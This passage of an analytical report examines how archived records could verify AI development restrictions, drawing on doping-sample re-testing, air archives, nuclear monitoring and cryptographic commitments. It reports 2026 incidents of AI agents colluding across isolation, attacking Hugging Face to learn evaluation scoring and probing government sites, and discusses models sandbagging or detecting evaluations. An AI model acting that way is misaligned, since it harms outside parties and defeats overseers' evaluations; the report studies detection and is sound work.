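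The 2027 changes to the storage rules are mostly clarifications. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, a laboratory may reanalyse a sample before the athlete is charged or after the case has ended, but in between it needs the athlete's consent or a hearing panel's approval. The new Code also brings together the purposes for which laboratories may analyse samples. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* lists the criteria for long-term storage among the changes to the testing standard.

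### Sochi and Moscow

Russian officials evaded an earlier version of these rules by tampering with the stored samples. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff of the anti-doping laboratory worked with officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. They secretly took bottles out of the secured area, opened caps that were supposed to show damage if anyone opened them, and replaced the urine with clean urine that the same athletes had given months earlier. The laboratory then tested the clean urine and reported negative results.

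The scheme came to light in May 2016, when the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had fled to the United States, described it to the New York Times. Nobody had detected it from the seals. WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate, and his experts found scratches inside the caps of stored bottles, like those they made when they opened such bottles themselves. Some samples contained more salt than human urine can contain, and two from women ice hockey players contained male DNA.

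These checks were possible only because the bottles were still in storage. Because the original urine was gone, investigators could tell from a scratched cap that somebody had opened the bottle, but not what the athlete had taken. The swap therefore still protected some dopers after it was discovered.

The Moscow laboratory, which Rodchenkov also ran, destroyed evidence more directly. WADA told it in December 2014 to keep its stored samples, but it disposed of 1,417 of them shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived.

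The laboratory's computer records were also tampered with. Investigators wanted its database because it could reveal positive tests that staff had covered up. In 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy made in 2015. Russia let WADA copy the official version in January 2019, and investigators compared the two. Somebody had removed or altered hundreds of suspicious results and the instrument files behind them, some in the weeks before the handover. The official version also contained planted messages that seemed intended to discredit Rodchenkov. WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russian sport, and an arbitration court halved the term in 2020.

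The first fix was a new bottle, released in 2017. In January 2018 the Cologne laboratory warned that people might be able to open it by hand once it had been frozen, and WADA advised the organisers of that year's Winter Olympics to use an older model. The rule changes have lasted longer. Since 2021 the Code has let WADA take any sample or data from a laboratory at any time, with or without notice, and resisting can count as tampering. The 2027 Code keeps this power and tightens the separation between anti-doping organisations and the national sports bodies and government departments that might want to protect their own athletes.

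The seals and custody records failed in Sochi, and in Moscow the people responsible for the records were themselves hiding something. In both cases WADA needed an insider to tell it where to look and material that the culprits could no longer reach.

### Air from Cape Grim

The Cape Grim Air Archive shows how much people can learn from stored samples when nobody is trying to corrupt them. Cape Grim is a headland in Tasmania that gets clean air from the Southern Ocean. In April 1978 scientists began filling metal cylinders with this air so that others could later test it for gases that nobody had yet measured or even discovered.

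Australia's Cape Grim archive has stored cylinders of air since 1978. It typically adds four to six a year and now holds about 170. *Cape Grim Air Archive*, a page by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, reports that researchers have analysed more than 100 gases in them. One is HCFC-133a, an industrial gas that nobody measured directly in the atmosphere until 2014, but the old cylinders extended its record back to 1978. *Archiving of Cape Grim air* describes similar work on sulphur hexafluoride and several refrigerant-type gases.

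Some useful evidence survived by luck. CSIRO (2009) described how a recreational diver offered scientists the air in a long-disused diving tank, which extended the record for some greenhouse gases back to at least 1970.

The archive works because its founders stored the air itself. A table of the gases that seemed important in 1978 would have left out HCFC-133a. The containers also must not change the air, so makers now polish the inside of each steel cylinder to keep the gases from reacting with it. Each analysis uses up some air, just as each doping test uses up some urine. An AI archive could copy its files without limit, but it would also have to keep the software needed to read them.

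### What an AI archive would hold

No such archive of AI development exists. The sizes below are rough estimates for a large developer, assuming about four bytes of text per token.

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | A trillion parameters, with the statistics needed to resume training; 100 snapshots | 1,000 terabytes per run |
| Training code and settings | Full history and software libraries | 10–100 gigabytes |
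| Training data | 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes |
| Chip logs | 100,000 chips, 100 bytes a second each | 300 terabytes a year |
| Hashes of network traffic | One busy 400-gigabit link, one hash per megabyte | 50 terabytes a year |
| Evaluation transcripts | 100,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens | 40 gigabytes |
| Records of agent activity | 10,000 agents, 10 million tokens a day each | 150 terabytes a year |

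A verifier could check compliance with a compute cap by re-running the training between two weight snapshots. Snapshots could also show whether a developer released the same model that it had tested. If a law banned models with a certain dangerous ability, evaluators could use a snapshot to test an old model again with better elicitation. Chips that log their own snapshots, as Shavit proposed, would keep only the hashes. A hash can confirm that a file handed over later is the right one, but nobody can run a model from its hash, so evaluators could not test a model if the developer had deleted its weights.

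Training code matters most for verifying a research ban. Someone reading code from 2027 in 2031 might recognise a technique that inspectors did not understand at the time. A hash of the code would be almost useless for this because nobody can search it for a technique. The code itself takes up so little space that keeping it costs little.

**Training data** could test a rule against training on certain material, such as methods for making viruses more dangerous. It also helps to test a compute cap. For most language models, each token of training takes about six operations per active parameter, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

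6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

nine times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer that went through the data twice would have used double that, so the verifier would need the training settings as well. If the archive holds a separate hash for every document, a verifier can find out whether a particular document was in the data, but only if its copy matches exactly. A single extra comma changes the hash.

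**Chip and network logs** could be used to check compliance with a cap or a pause, and are the closest thing in AI to the frozen urine samples used in anti-doping. The classifiers discussed earlier missed many training runs that were disguised in ways new to them. Once researchers learn of a new disguise, they can train a better classifier and run it on old logs. This requires the original readings, since a hash or the old classifier's result would not be enough. A building's power meter that takes two readings a second produces only about half a gigabyte a year, so a verifier could keep every reading.

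Network traffic is too large to keep. One busy 400-gigabit link carries over 4,000 terabytes a day, so the taps described earlier record hashes instead. Even so, a cluster with 100,000 such links would produce up to five million terabytes of hashes a year. Taking one hash per gigabyte would cut that to about 5,000 terabytes, but a replay would then have to reproduce a whole gigabyte exactly before the verifier could confirm any part of it. And if the developer no longer has the data needed for a replay, the verifier can't use the hashes to find out what the traffic contained.

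**Evaluation transcripts** could help inspectors check whether a developer met a duty to evaluate a model before release. Later readers would need the full text to score the answers again or look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The transcripts don't show what else the model could have done, so they are much more useful if the archive also holds the weights and the tools the evaluators used.

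**Records of agent activity** contain the commands, messages and code of AI systems that work on their own. Inspectors could use them to check whether a company had followed a rule requiring human approval for certain actions, or a ban on research that it might otherwise have left to its agents. A hash of a log would let a developer prove that it had not edited the log after an accident, but inspectors would need the logs themselves to search a year of activity for a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of at the time.

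Verifiers may also need stored conversations with users to replay inference. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these conversations for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model. Their assumptions imply about 2% for ten years of storage. The real cost would probably be lower, because they assume that a drive lasts only one year.

Storage is cheap for the other items too. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for two terabytes. At that price, the drives for the 1,000 terabytes of snapshots would cost $45,000, before backup copies and replacements. That is about 0.3% of the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be about $14 million at the chip speed and price assumed earlier. Developers are more likely to object to keeping so many secrets in one place than to the cost.

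### What a hash can prove

Handing over a hash in this way is called a cryptographic commitment. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins with 2cf24dba. "Hello" with a capital H gives a code that begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code, or to recover a file from its code except by guessing.

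Suppose a developer writes that its latest run used 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a cap of 10²⁴, and gives the verifier only the hash of that sentence. Two years later, the verifier asks for the sentence and computes its hash again. If the developer has changed even one digit, the two hashes will not match.

If a record is short, the verifier could guess it. With two-digit figures and ten possible powers of ten, there are only 900 versions of the sentence to try. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence before computing the hash, and revealing the number only when it reveals the sentence.

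For an archive of a million files, the developer can hash each file, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left. The verifier needs to store only that 32-byte hash. To prove that a file belongs to the archive, the developer provides the file and about 20 of the intermediate hashes, and the other files stay private. The developer can also delete one person's data but keep its hash, so the proofs for all the other files still work.

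But a commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer handed over the hash. If the run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer can commit to a false figure and later prove that the figure hasn't been altered. It can also keep a second log and never disclose it. The drug tests in Sochi had the same weakness, since the laboratory accurately tested urine that had been swapped. The verifier therefore still needs the replays and meter readings described earlier.

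A developer could also commit to several versions of a record and later reveal whichever suits it. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only one numbered hash a day, at a fixed time, and investigating every gap. It should collect each hash soon after the events it records, before the developer knows which records will matter.

If the Moscow laboratory had given WADA a hash of its database in 2015, WADA would have known in 2019 that the official version had changed, even without the whistleblower. But it would still have needed the whistleblower's full copy to identify the missing results.

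Hash methods can also become unsafe over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method that people once trusted. An archive meant to last for decades should add hashes from a newer method while the old one is still safe.

### Who keeps the archive

Developers would most easily accept an archive that stays in their own buildings, because they already store much of this material and no rival would hold their weights. But a developer that had broken the rules could then destroy the evidence. A hash cannot restore a lost file, so the agreement would have to treat missing records as a violation in themselves, much as the anti-doping Code can treat resistance as tampering. That rule could penalize an honest developer whose disks failed, which is a good reason to require a second copy at another site.

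If the verifier holds the archive, the developer cannot destroy it. But if the verifier is a rival government, it would then have the developer's most valuable files, and could alter them to fake a violation. The developer could guard against forgery by keeping its own hashes of the files, but it could not undo the theft of a design once the government had read it.

Joint locks are a compromise in which neither side can decrypt the stored files alone. The files stay in a room with both sides' seals and cameras, where a machine encrypts them and splits the key between the two sides. A real key would have 256 binary digits, but a four-digit key, 1011, is enough to show how the split works. The machine gives the developer a random number, such as 0110, and gives the verifier 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the developer's number differ. The two sides can recover the key by combining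 their numbers, but neither side can learn anything about it from its own number.

With two shares of the key, either side can keep the archive closed by refusing to cooperate. The machine could instead create three shares, give the third to a neutral body, and let any two open the archive. The verifier and the neutral body could then open it without the developer, so the developer would have to trust them not to conspire. It would also have to trust the machine, which briefly holds the whole key. Baker and colleagues want both sides to secure the trusted clusters that analyse such data, and an archive could share the same building and guards.

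The verifier could hold the hashes and the power readings from its own meters, because these reveal relatively little, while weights, code and conversations could stay in the developer's country under jointly controlled locks. Before the first inspection, the parties would have to agree on what justifies opening the archive, or they would have to negotiate each request separately.

### Theft, privacy and future tools

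An archive of weight snapshots would be a very attractive target for thieves. Encryption helps, but a thief could copy the encrypted files now and decrypt them later, for example with a future quantum computer if the files use older kinds of encryption. A treaty might also require developers to destroy a dangerous model, and a snapshot in the archive would preserve it. Governments would have to decide whether being able to test the model again matters more than being sure that nobody can ever run it.

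Storing conversations with users raises a different objection, since they may include medical details or official secrets. In May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to store less data. Large customers could keep their own records and provide them on request, and small ones could be exempt if the verifier checks a sample of them and confirms that they are small. The developer could delete most data after a few days if no discrepancy appears. Or the verifier could pick conversations at random from a list of hashes, without seeing the text, and the developer would store only those. The developer must not know in advance which conversations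 will be picked, so the verifier should choose them after the developer has answered the user.

Material that is deleted early cannot be re-tested. Keeping a random 0.1% of conversations for ten years and deleting the rest would still let a later verifier look for widespread violations, and the deleted conversations could no longer be stolen.

From 2027, anti-doping organisations will keep records of where athletes said they could be found for ten years. In a consultation by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), 32% of the athletes who responded had concerns about this, 43% had none and the rest were unsure. WADA kept the ten-year period because investigators have found such records increasingly useful for detecting violations.

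The risk Daley raised, that future tools will extract secrets from old records, is the hardest to judge. He writes in War on the Rocks that summary reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip failures can reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this information with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers.

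This risk comes with the archive's purpose, which is to let better methods be used on old material. Anti-doping rules address it by limiting how samples are used. Laboratories may re-analyse a sample to enforce the rules, but research beyond that needs the athlete's written consent. A government would have little confidence in a rival's promise to respect such limits. It could rely more on joint locks that release only an agreed answer, and on a fixed date when both sides destroy their shares of the key so that neither can read the files.

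How long to wait depends on the item. Power readings from 2027 may be harmless by 2037. By then, the weights of a 2027 model would be commercially worthless but could still be dangerous if the model could help someone make a weapon.

### What AI law already requires

Existing laws require developers to keep documents and some logs, but not the material that a later verifier would most want to test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It sets a minimum of six months for the logs that such a system generates automatically, unless another law requires longer.

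The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, including details of the training process and the compute used. If a developer is based outside the EU, its EU representative must normally hold a copy for ten years after the model's release. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years, so that a regulator can see what they changed.

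California's SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the full text for five years. New York's legislature passed the stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, which include AI services, to keep network logs for at least six months.

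None of these laws requires developers to keep weight snapshots or training data, or to give anyone a hash. An inspector in 2032 could read a company's 2026 account of its compute use but might have nothing to check it against. Legislators can require companies to keep files later, but that will not recover what companies have already deleted. A hash handed over in 2028 also cannot prove that a log from 2026 is the original. Providing a daily hash costs and reveals almost nothing, so governments could require it well before they agree on any limit that the records might be used to check.

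## What re-testing has found

The longest record of re-testing stored samples comes from the Olympic Games. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept the doping samples from every Games since Athens in 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*.

### Beijing, London and Rio

The re-testing programmes for Beijing 2008 and London 2012 have found more violations than those for any other Olympics. The IOC did much of this work shortly before the 2016 Games in Rio, and announced that sports bodies had suspended 41 athletes who would have been eligible to compete there. It later handed the work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body founded in 2018. The table draws on the IOC's factsheet on Beijing (2017) and the ITA's final report on London, *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

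| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Samples re-tested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found | 65 | 73 |
| Medals | 43 of the 65 athletes had won one | 31 withdrawn |

The IOC announced the last of the Beijing decisions on this list in April 2017, more than eight years after the Games. The London samples reached their eight-year limit in 2020, but the legal cases continued, and the ITA did not close the programme until December 2022. By then the IOC had reallocated 46 medals, more than it had withdrawn, because taking away a gold can move three other athletes up a place.

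Re-testing of the Rio samples is nearly finished and has found much less. The ITA reported in January that the programme had produced ten adverse findings (ITA, 2026), and it reported another in March (ITA, 2026). An adverse finding is a laboratory result that the athlete can still contest. The ITA reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport confirmed one of them on 18 September 2026, against a Belarusian wrestler who had given the sample on 12 August 2016. The ruling came just after the ten-year limit, but the ITA had notified the wrestler in time.

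The Winter Games have produced few late doping cases, apart from those in the Sochi scandal. The IOC re-tested 1,195 of the 1,710 urine samples from Vancouver 2010, including those of every medallist, according to CGTN's *IOC completes retesting of 2010 Winter Olympics urine samples*. The re-tests led to one case, against a Slovenian biathlete. IPC's *PyeongChang 2018 Paralympic Winter Games* reported that re-tests from the Vancouver Paralympics found nothing.

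Old records have exposed more athletes than any of these programmes. The Moscow laboratory's database of results recorded between 2012 and 2015, together with samples stored there, has led to sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports, according to Nemzeti Sport's *Doppingvétségért összesen 291 oroszt büntetett a WADA a moszkvai laboradatok alapján* (2026). Cases were still ending in November 2026, when the ITA announced sanctions against four rowers. Many of the 291 athletes had failed an ordinary test at the time and the laboratory had covered it up, so investigators needed the original results more than better chemistry.

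### Why old samples turned positive

Most of the London cases came from a new way of detecting anabolic steroids, which build muscle. The liver breaks a steroid down into substances called metabolites, which leave the body in urine. Some metabolites appear in large amounts but are gone within days, while others persist for weeks in trace amounts. The longest-lasting metabolite is the most useful marker, as *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* points out, but a laboratory first has to discover it.

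The anti-doping laboratory in Cologne began using the term "long-term metabolite" in 1995, according to Schänzer, Fusshöller and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term Metabolites of AAS*. Testing for such a metabolite can make a drug detectable for much longer, as with stanozolol, a steroid popular with weightlifters. *Determination of stanozolol and 3′-hydroxystanozolol in rat hair, urine and serum* reports that laboratories could generally find stanozolol's older markers for about six days. Schänzer, Guddat and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding analytical possibilities*, described a method that detected a single 5 mg dose for up to 28 days.

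Suppose a hundred athletes stopped taking stanozolol at times spread evenly over the 60 days before their test. A test that can detect the drug for six days after the last dose would catch ten of them, and one that can detect it for 28 days would catch about 47. The real gain was probably larger, because athletes who knew how long the old markers lasted could stop just early enough to pass the 2012 test, but they could not plan around a test that did not exist yet.

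The other steroid behind many of the late cases is dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, which East Germany once gave its athletes. Timofey Sobolevsky and Grigory Rodchenkov of the Moscow laboratory described several of its long-lasting metabolites around the time of the London Games. Rodchenkov was also helping Russian athletes to dope, and testing for these metabolites later exposed some of them.

In *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021) counted 61 weightlifters whose samples from Beijing or London failed a re-test. These two steroids made up 83% of the substances found, and 58 of the 61 athletes had taken at least one. In the men's 94 kg class in London, eight lifters failed, including all three medallists. Most of what re-testing found in the sport therefore depended on a single improvement in chemistry, without which the same samples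 would still count as clean.

This also helps to explain the small number from Rio. The laboratory there already had the new steroid method in 2016 (ITA, 2023), so it could catch the kind of doper who had escaped during the London Games. But nearly all of Russia's track and field athletes and its whole weightlifting team were banned from Rio, and Russians had accounted for 21 of the 73 London cases. Some dopers may also have stopped earlier or switched drugs. A fall in late discoveries can mean that the first test improved, that fewer people cheated or that the cheats found a method nobody can detect yet, and the number alone doesn't show which.

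Detecting smaller traces can lead to disputes over where they came from. *Further Insights* notes that athletes have contested findings based only on long-term metabolites, arguing that the trace came from a contaminated supplement or from contact with another person. A verifier who re-tests old computer logs with a more sensitive classifier should expect similar disputes, because the classifier will also flag more innocent work that looks like training.

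Testing uses up urine samples, so the timing of a re-test also matters. The IOC said in 2017 that it preferred to keep most London samples until close to the eight-year limit, in case better tests for blood-boosting drugs and growth hormone arrived. Before the 2024 Games in Paris, the ITA re-tested the Rio samples of athletes who were still competing, and it re-tested the others in 2025. A verifier's stored files wouldn't be used up, so it could apply every new method as soon as it appeared. But every re-test would add false alarms, so the verifier would need to confirm any flag with a different method.

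### Samples chosen on suspicion

About 6% of the re-tested Beijing samples and 2.7% of the London ones led to a violation. The IOC and the ITA picked samples that seemed likely to fail, so neither figure is the rate of doping among Olympic athletes. The ITA considered the athlete, the country, the demands of the sport and any intelligence. Its breakdown of the London samples shows that the results were uneven across sports.

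| Sport | Samples available | Re-tested | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 138 | 135 | 36 |
| Athletics | 673 | 540 | 28 |
| Aquatics | 591 | 483 | 1 |
| Rowing | 177 | 162 | 0 |
| Football | 277 | 74 | 0 |

Re-testing found one violation for every four samples in weightlifting and one for nearly 500 in aquatics, so selecting a different mix of sports from the same pool of athletes would have changed the overall rate. The rate also fell as the programme widened. By November 2017 the IOC had selected 584 London samples and dealt with 44 cases, or 7.5%. The roughly 2,100 samples that followed produced 29 more cases, about 1.4%, even though some of them came from targeted re-tests of Russian athletes.

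The ITA eventually re-tested enough samples to allow a rough estimate of what a complete re-test would have found. Its breakdown adds up to about 4,000 available samples, of which about 1,300 were never re-tested. If those were all clean, the 73 violations would amount to 1.8% of the available samples. If they had failed at the later rate of 1.4%, there would have been about 17 more violations, and the overall rate would be 2.2%.

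Even that figure includes only the samples in which the new tests could detect a banned drug. An athlete who stopped taking steroids two months before the Games would still have passed. The surveys of athletes described earlier asked about doping at any time in a year and gave much higher figures. The IOC has since set aside up to $5 million to store samples that other bodies collect in the months before a Games, when athletes are more likely to be taking steroids.

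The same caution applies to a verifier of AI restrictions that starts with the developers it suspects. If three of the first ten suspicious training runs are illegal, it should not announce that 30% of the industry is cheating, because an estimate for the whole industry requires the random sample mentioned earlier.

### A tremor in June 2020

A metabolite in a re-tested urine sample can identify the drug, but other stored records show only that an event occurred. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion, a method of evasion that Albert Latter analysed in 1959. China denied the accusation.

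The CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, replied that its network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear explosion on that date. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at China's Lop Nor test site, and that the event did not resemble an earthquake or a mining blast.

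The CTBTO re-examined the station's data and confirmed that it contained two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can reliably detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far below that level. He said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

So the stored records established that the ground shook, when, and roughly how strongly. By a common formula for explosions in hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, as in the Mississippi experiment, the explosion could have been nearly 400 tonnes. Both figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but they make a large, unmuffled test very unlikely.

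The records could not show whether there was an explosion. Seismologists usually distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave, because an explosion mainly pushes outward while an earthquake also shears the rock sideways. In a very weak signal, background noise can hide one kind of wave. Better software may extract a little more information from the same recording, but it can't recover a wave that the noise covered completely.

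Records from stations closer to Lop Nor would help much more, but China controls most of them. Xenon gas leaking from the site could have proved that an explosion was nuclear. But the most useful form of xenon has a half-life of about five days, so none would have been left to collect by 2026.

How the Americans came to look at that day also matters. More than a million earthquakes of this size happen around the world each year. A tremor at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 would be significant if separate intelligence had already pointed to that date. But if analysts had searched years of recordings for anything odd, they would probably have found something even if China had never tested. The same applies to searching an archive of AI logs, so a verifier should record what it is looking for before it begins.

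In an AI archive, power readings are more like seismograms, and weight snapshots are more like urine samples. A power trace from 2027 might show three weeks of rhythmic activity in a building, while the weights could show what that activity had produced.

### Incidents that AI companies found late

Several times in 2026, AI companies took weeks or months to discover or disclose that their own agents had done things nobody had authorised. None of these incidents broke a treaty or a cap on development, but they are the first real cases in which people had to use stored records to reconstruct what large numbers of AI agents had done.

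| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during evaluations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed American government websites | Summer | Late September |

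The last column partly reflects when the companies chose to speak publicly, and they may have known earlier. Still, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and did so four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. A company can have complete logs of an incident and not know it happened, because nobody has had a reason to read them. The first public sign came from outside, as in most of the nuclear cases.

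METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent review of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. It found from OpenAI's records that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have counted the agents itself, because it would have seen only the traffic that reached its systems.

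METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. This conclusion is less certain than the counts because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote. But METR could hardly have assessed the agents' purpose without the stored text, since a log of network connections alone would have supported only a count.

Reading all of those messages at one per minute would take a person about seven months of full-time work. Reviewers therefore need software to select what they read, and if that software is an AI model, they should check a random sample of what it discarded.

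Verifying restrictions likewise requires records that exist before anyone suspects a problem and somebody responsible for reading them, and an outside clue makes the search far easier. A verifier could also compare two parties' logs. If Hugging Face's servers recorded a connection that was missing from OpenAI's logs, the verifier would know that OpenAI's record was incomplete.

A developer that had deliberately broken a cap would have less reason than OpenAI to provide records. OpenAI had an interest in finding out what its agents had done in these incidents, but the developer, like the Moscow laboratory, would be keeping records that could be used to convict it. No law required OpenAI to give anyone hashes of its logs in advance, so a reviewer in METR's position has to rely partly on the company to assure them that nothing is missing. The incidents show what an investigator can do with good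 records and a cooperative owner, which is probably close to the best case.

### Testing an old model again

Evaluators get better at using a model even when its weights stay the same. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM, the company's largest language model at the time, on school mathematics problems. The model solved about 18% when the prompt contained a few examples with only their answers, and about 57% when the examples also showed the reasoning. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues then raised the score to about 74%, still with the same weights, by having the model attempt each problem many times and taking the most common answer.

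If a rule had forbidden the release of any model that could solve half of these problems, an evaluator using the first prompt would have cleared PaLM, a false negative even though nobody had hidden anything. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this kind, including better prompts, tools and additional training. They estimated that most of them helped as much as a fivefold increase in the original training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

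To re-test a stored model, an evaluator would first check the weights against the hash the developer provided, then repeat the original evaluation with the same prompts and software. If the score differs from the original, either the files or the setup doesn't match what the developer reported, and the evaluator has to resolve that before applying the new method.

A higher score on a re-test could mean that the developer or the model held back the first time, that the new method is better, or both. The new method might also add an ability the model lacked. Additional training can teach a model new things as well as uncover what it already knows, and a web-search tool in 2031 would find answers that nobody had published in 2027. Evaluators can avoid the search problem by limiting the tools to material from the model's own time. They should also write some new questions, which an old model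 can't have seen in training.

To separate the remaining explanations, the evaluator could run the same method on control models whose history it knows:

| Control model | What its result would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary models from the same period with similar original scores | How much the new method adds to any model |
| A model that the evaluator trained to hide the ability | Whether the method can uncover hiding |
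| A model trained without any material on the subject | How much the method teaches |

Suppose that a stored model scored 40% in 2027 and scores 70% with the new method, a gain of 30 points. Five ordinary models, used as controls, gain 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 points, an average of 20. These gains vary so much that a sixth ordinary model could be expected, with 95% confidence, to gain anywhere from 6 to 34 points. The stored model's gain falls within that range, so the 10 points above the average are not strong enough evidence of hidden capability to support an accusation.

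With twenty controls that varied as much, the range would narrow to between about 10 and just under 30 points, and the stored model would fall slightly outside it. But there may not be twenty comparable frontier models, and rival developers would have to let somebody test theirs. Governments could make this easier by storing control models now, including some trained to underperform.

Even a gain far outside the normal range would not prove intent to deceive. The stored model might respond unusually well to the new method because its developer trained it differently, or it might have detected the original evaluation and underperformed without the developer's knowledge. The evaluator could check the training data and code for signs of deliberate underperformance, so the stored weights are more useful if the developer has archived these too.

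Whether the higher score shows a breach also depends on the wording of the rule. The ITA tested the London samples for substances that were already prohibited in 2012, so a better test did not change what athletes were allowed to do. A ban on releasing any model with a certain ability could work in the same way, and the developer would be in breach whatever the reason for the first low score. But if the developer only had a duty to test with the best methods of 2027, a higher score from a method invented in 2031 would not show whether it had met that duty. In that case, how much of the gain the control models shared would matter a great deal.

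### What no re-test can find

Re-testing can catch doping that an earlier test missed, but only if the stored sample contains evidence of it. If an athlete doped in January and gave urine only in August, the sample may contain nothing that any future method could detect. The IOC's decision to store samples from before the Games reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping only the released model would create the same problem for AI. A developer could have trained a more capable version, used it privately and deleted it, and analyzing the released weights would not recover it.

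Some surviving material is too poor in quality to re-test. A verifier that keeps only one power reading a minute can't look for a pattern that repeats every few seconds. The Kazakh station's 2020 recording is similarly limited by the background noise that day.

A training run at an undeclared site leaves no logs or snapshots in the archive, but its effects might still show up in declared material. If a developer used the outputs of a secretly trained strong model to train a declared one, the declared model might be better than its recorded data and compute could explain. Evaluators may recognise such a mismatch more easily in 2031 than in 2027, once they know better how much compute each ability required. But an unusually good algorithm would produce the same mismatch, so finding one would at most give the verifier a reason to resume its search for missing chips and buildings.

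## Judging the evidence and responding

A verifier is more likely to have a power reading that is slightly too high, a gap in the records and a tip that nobody can confirm than to find a forbidden model with its training log. Anti-doping organisations have the same problem, because a drug may leave an athlete's body within days while its effect on the blood lasts for weeks. In 2009 they introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which uses those effects as evidence of doping.

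### The Athlete Biological Passport

The passport is a record of one athlete's blood values over months or years. The main values are haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are newly formed:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(% of new red cells).

An athlete with 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1% new red blood cells scores 90. A blood transfusion raises haemoglobin, and the body responds by making fewer new cells, as it also does when an athlete stops taking EPO. The score is 129 at 165 g/L and 0.36% new cells.

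Software calculates a normal range for each athlete by Bayesian updating. It starts from the values of similar people and gives more weight to the athlete's own readings as they accumulate. Suppose that undoped men average 150 g/L, that their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 9, and that one man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. Before his first test, the range that should contain 99% of readings is 123 to 177. After four tests, his readings average 142 and have 93% of the weight, and the range narrows to 128 to 157. A reading of 160 would have looked normal at the first test but is now suspicious.

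WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* uses a 99% range of this kind, so an undoped athlete has about a 10% chance of at least one abnormal haemoglobin reading in ten tests. An abnormal reading therefore leads only to a review. An expert who does not know the athlete's name judges whether doping explains the record better than normal variation or illness does. If the expert concludes "likely doping", two more experts judge the same data without seeing that opinion. The organisation brings a charge only if all three agree, and still agree after considering any explanation from the athlete. The experts don't have to work out which method the athlete used or when.

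The percentages are easy to misread. *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a review of the statistics, gives a scale on which a result of 99.8% or more means "practically proved doping". But the software calculates only how rarely an undoped athlete would produce such a reading. The probability that the athlete doped also depends on how common doping is. If a test catches 29% of dopers and wrongly flags 1% of undoped athletes, 76% of the athletes it flags are dopers when 10% of those tested dope, but only 23% are when 1% dope.

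### How much the passport catches

In the 2019 trial of EPO described earlier, two experts each recognised 21 of the 23 treated cyclists from passport-style records. One expert cleared all 24 cyclists on the placebo, and the other wrongly suspected one. However, Heuberger and colleagues counted "suspicious" as a detection, and the experts rated only 14 and 15 cyclists as clearly positive. Under WADA's rules, a suspicious record leads to more testing, not to a charge, so about 60% to 65% is a better estimate of the share of treated cyclists that an initial reviewer would have sent on to the next stage of a case. The trial also used an approximation of WADA's software because the researchers could not obtain the original.

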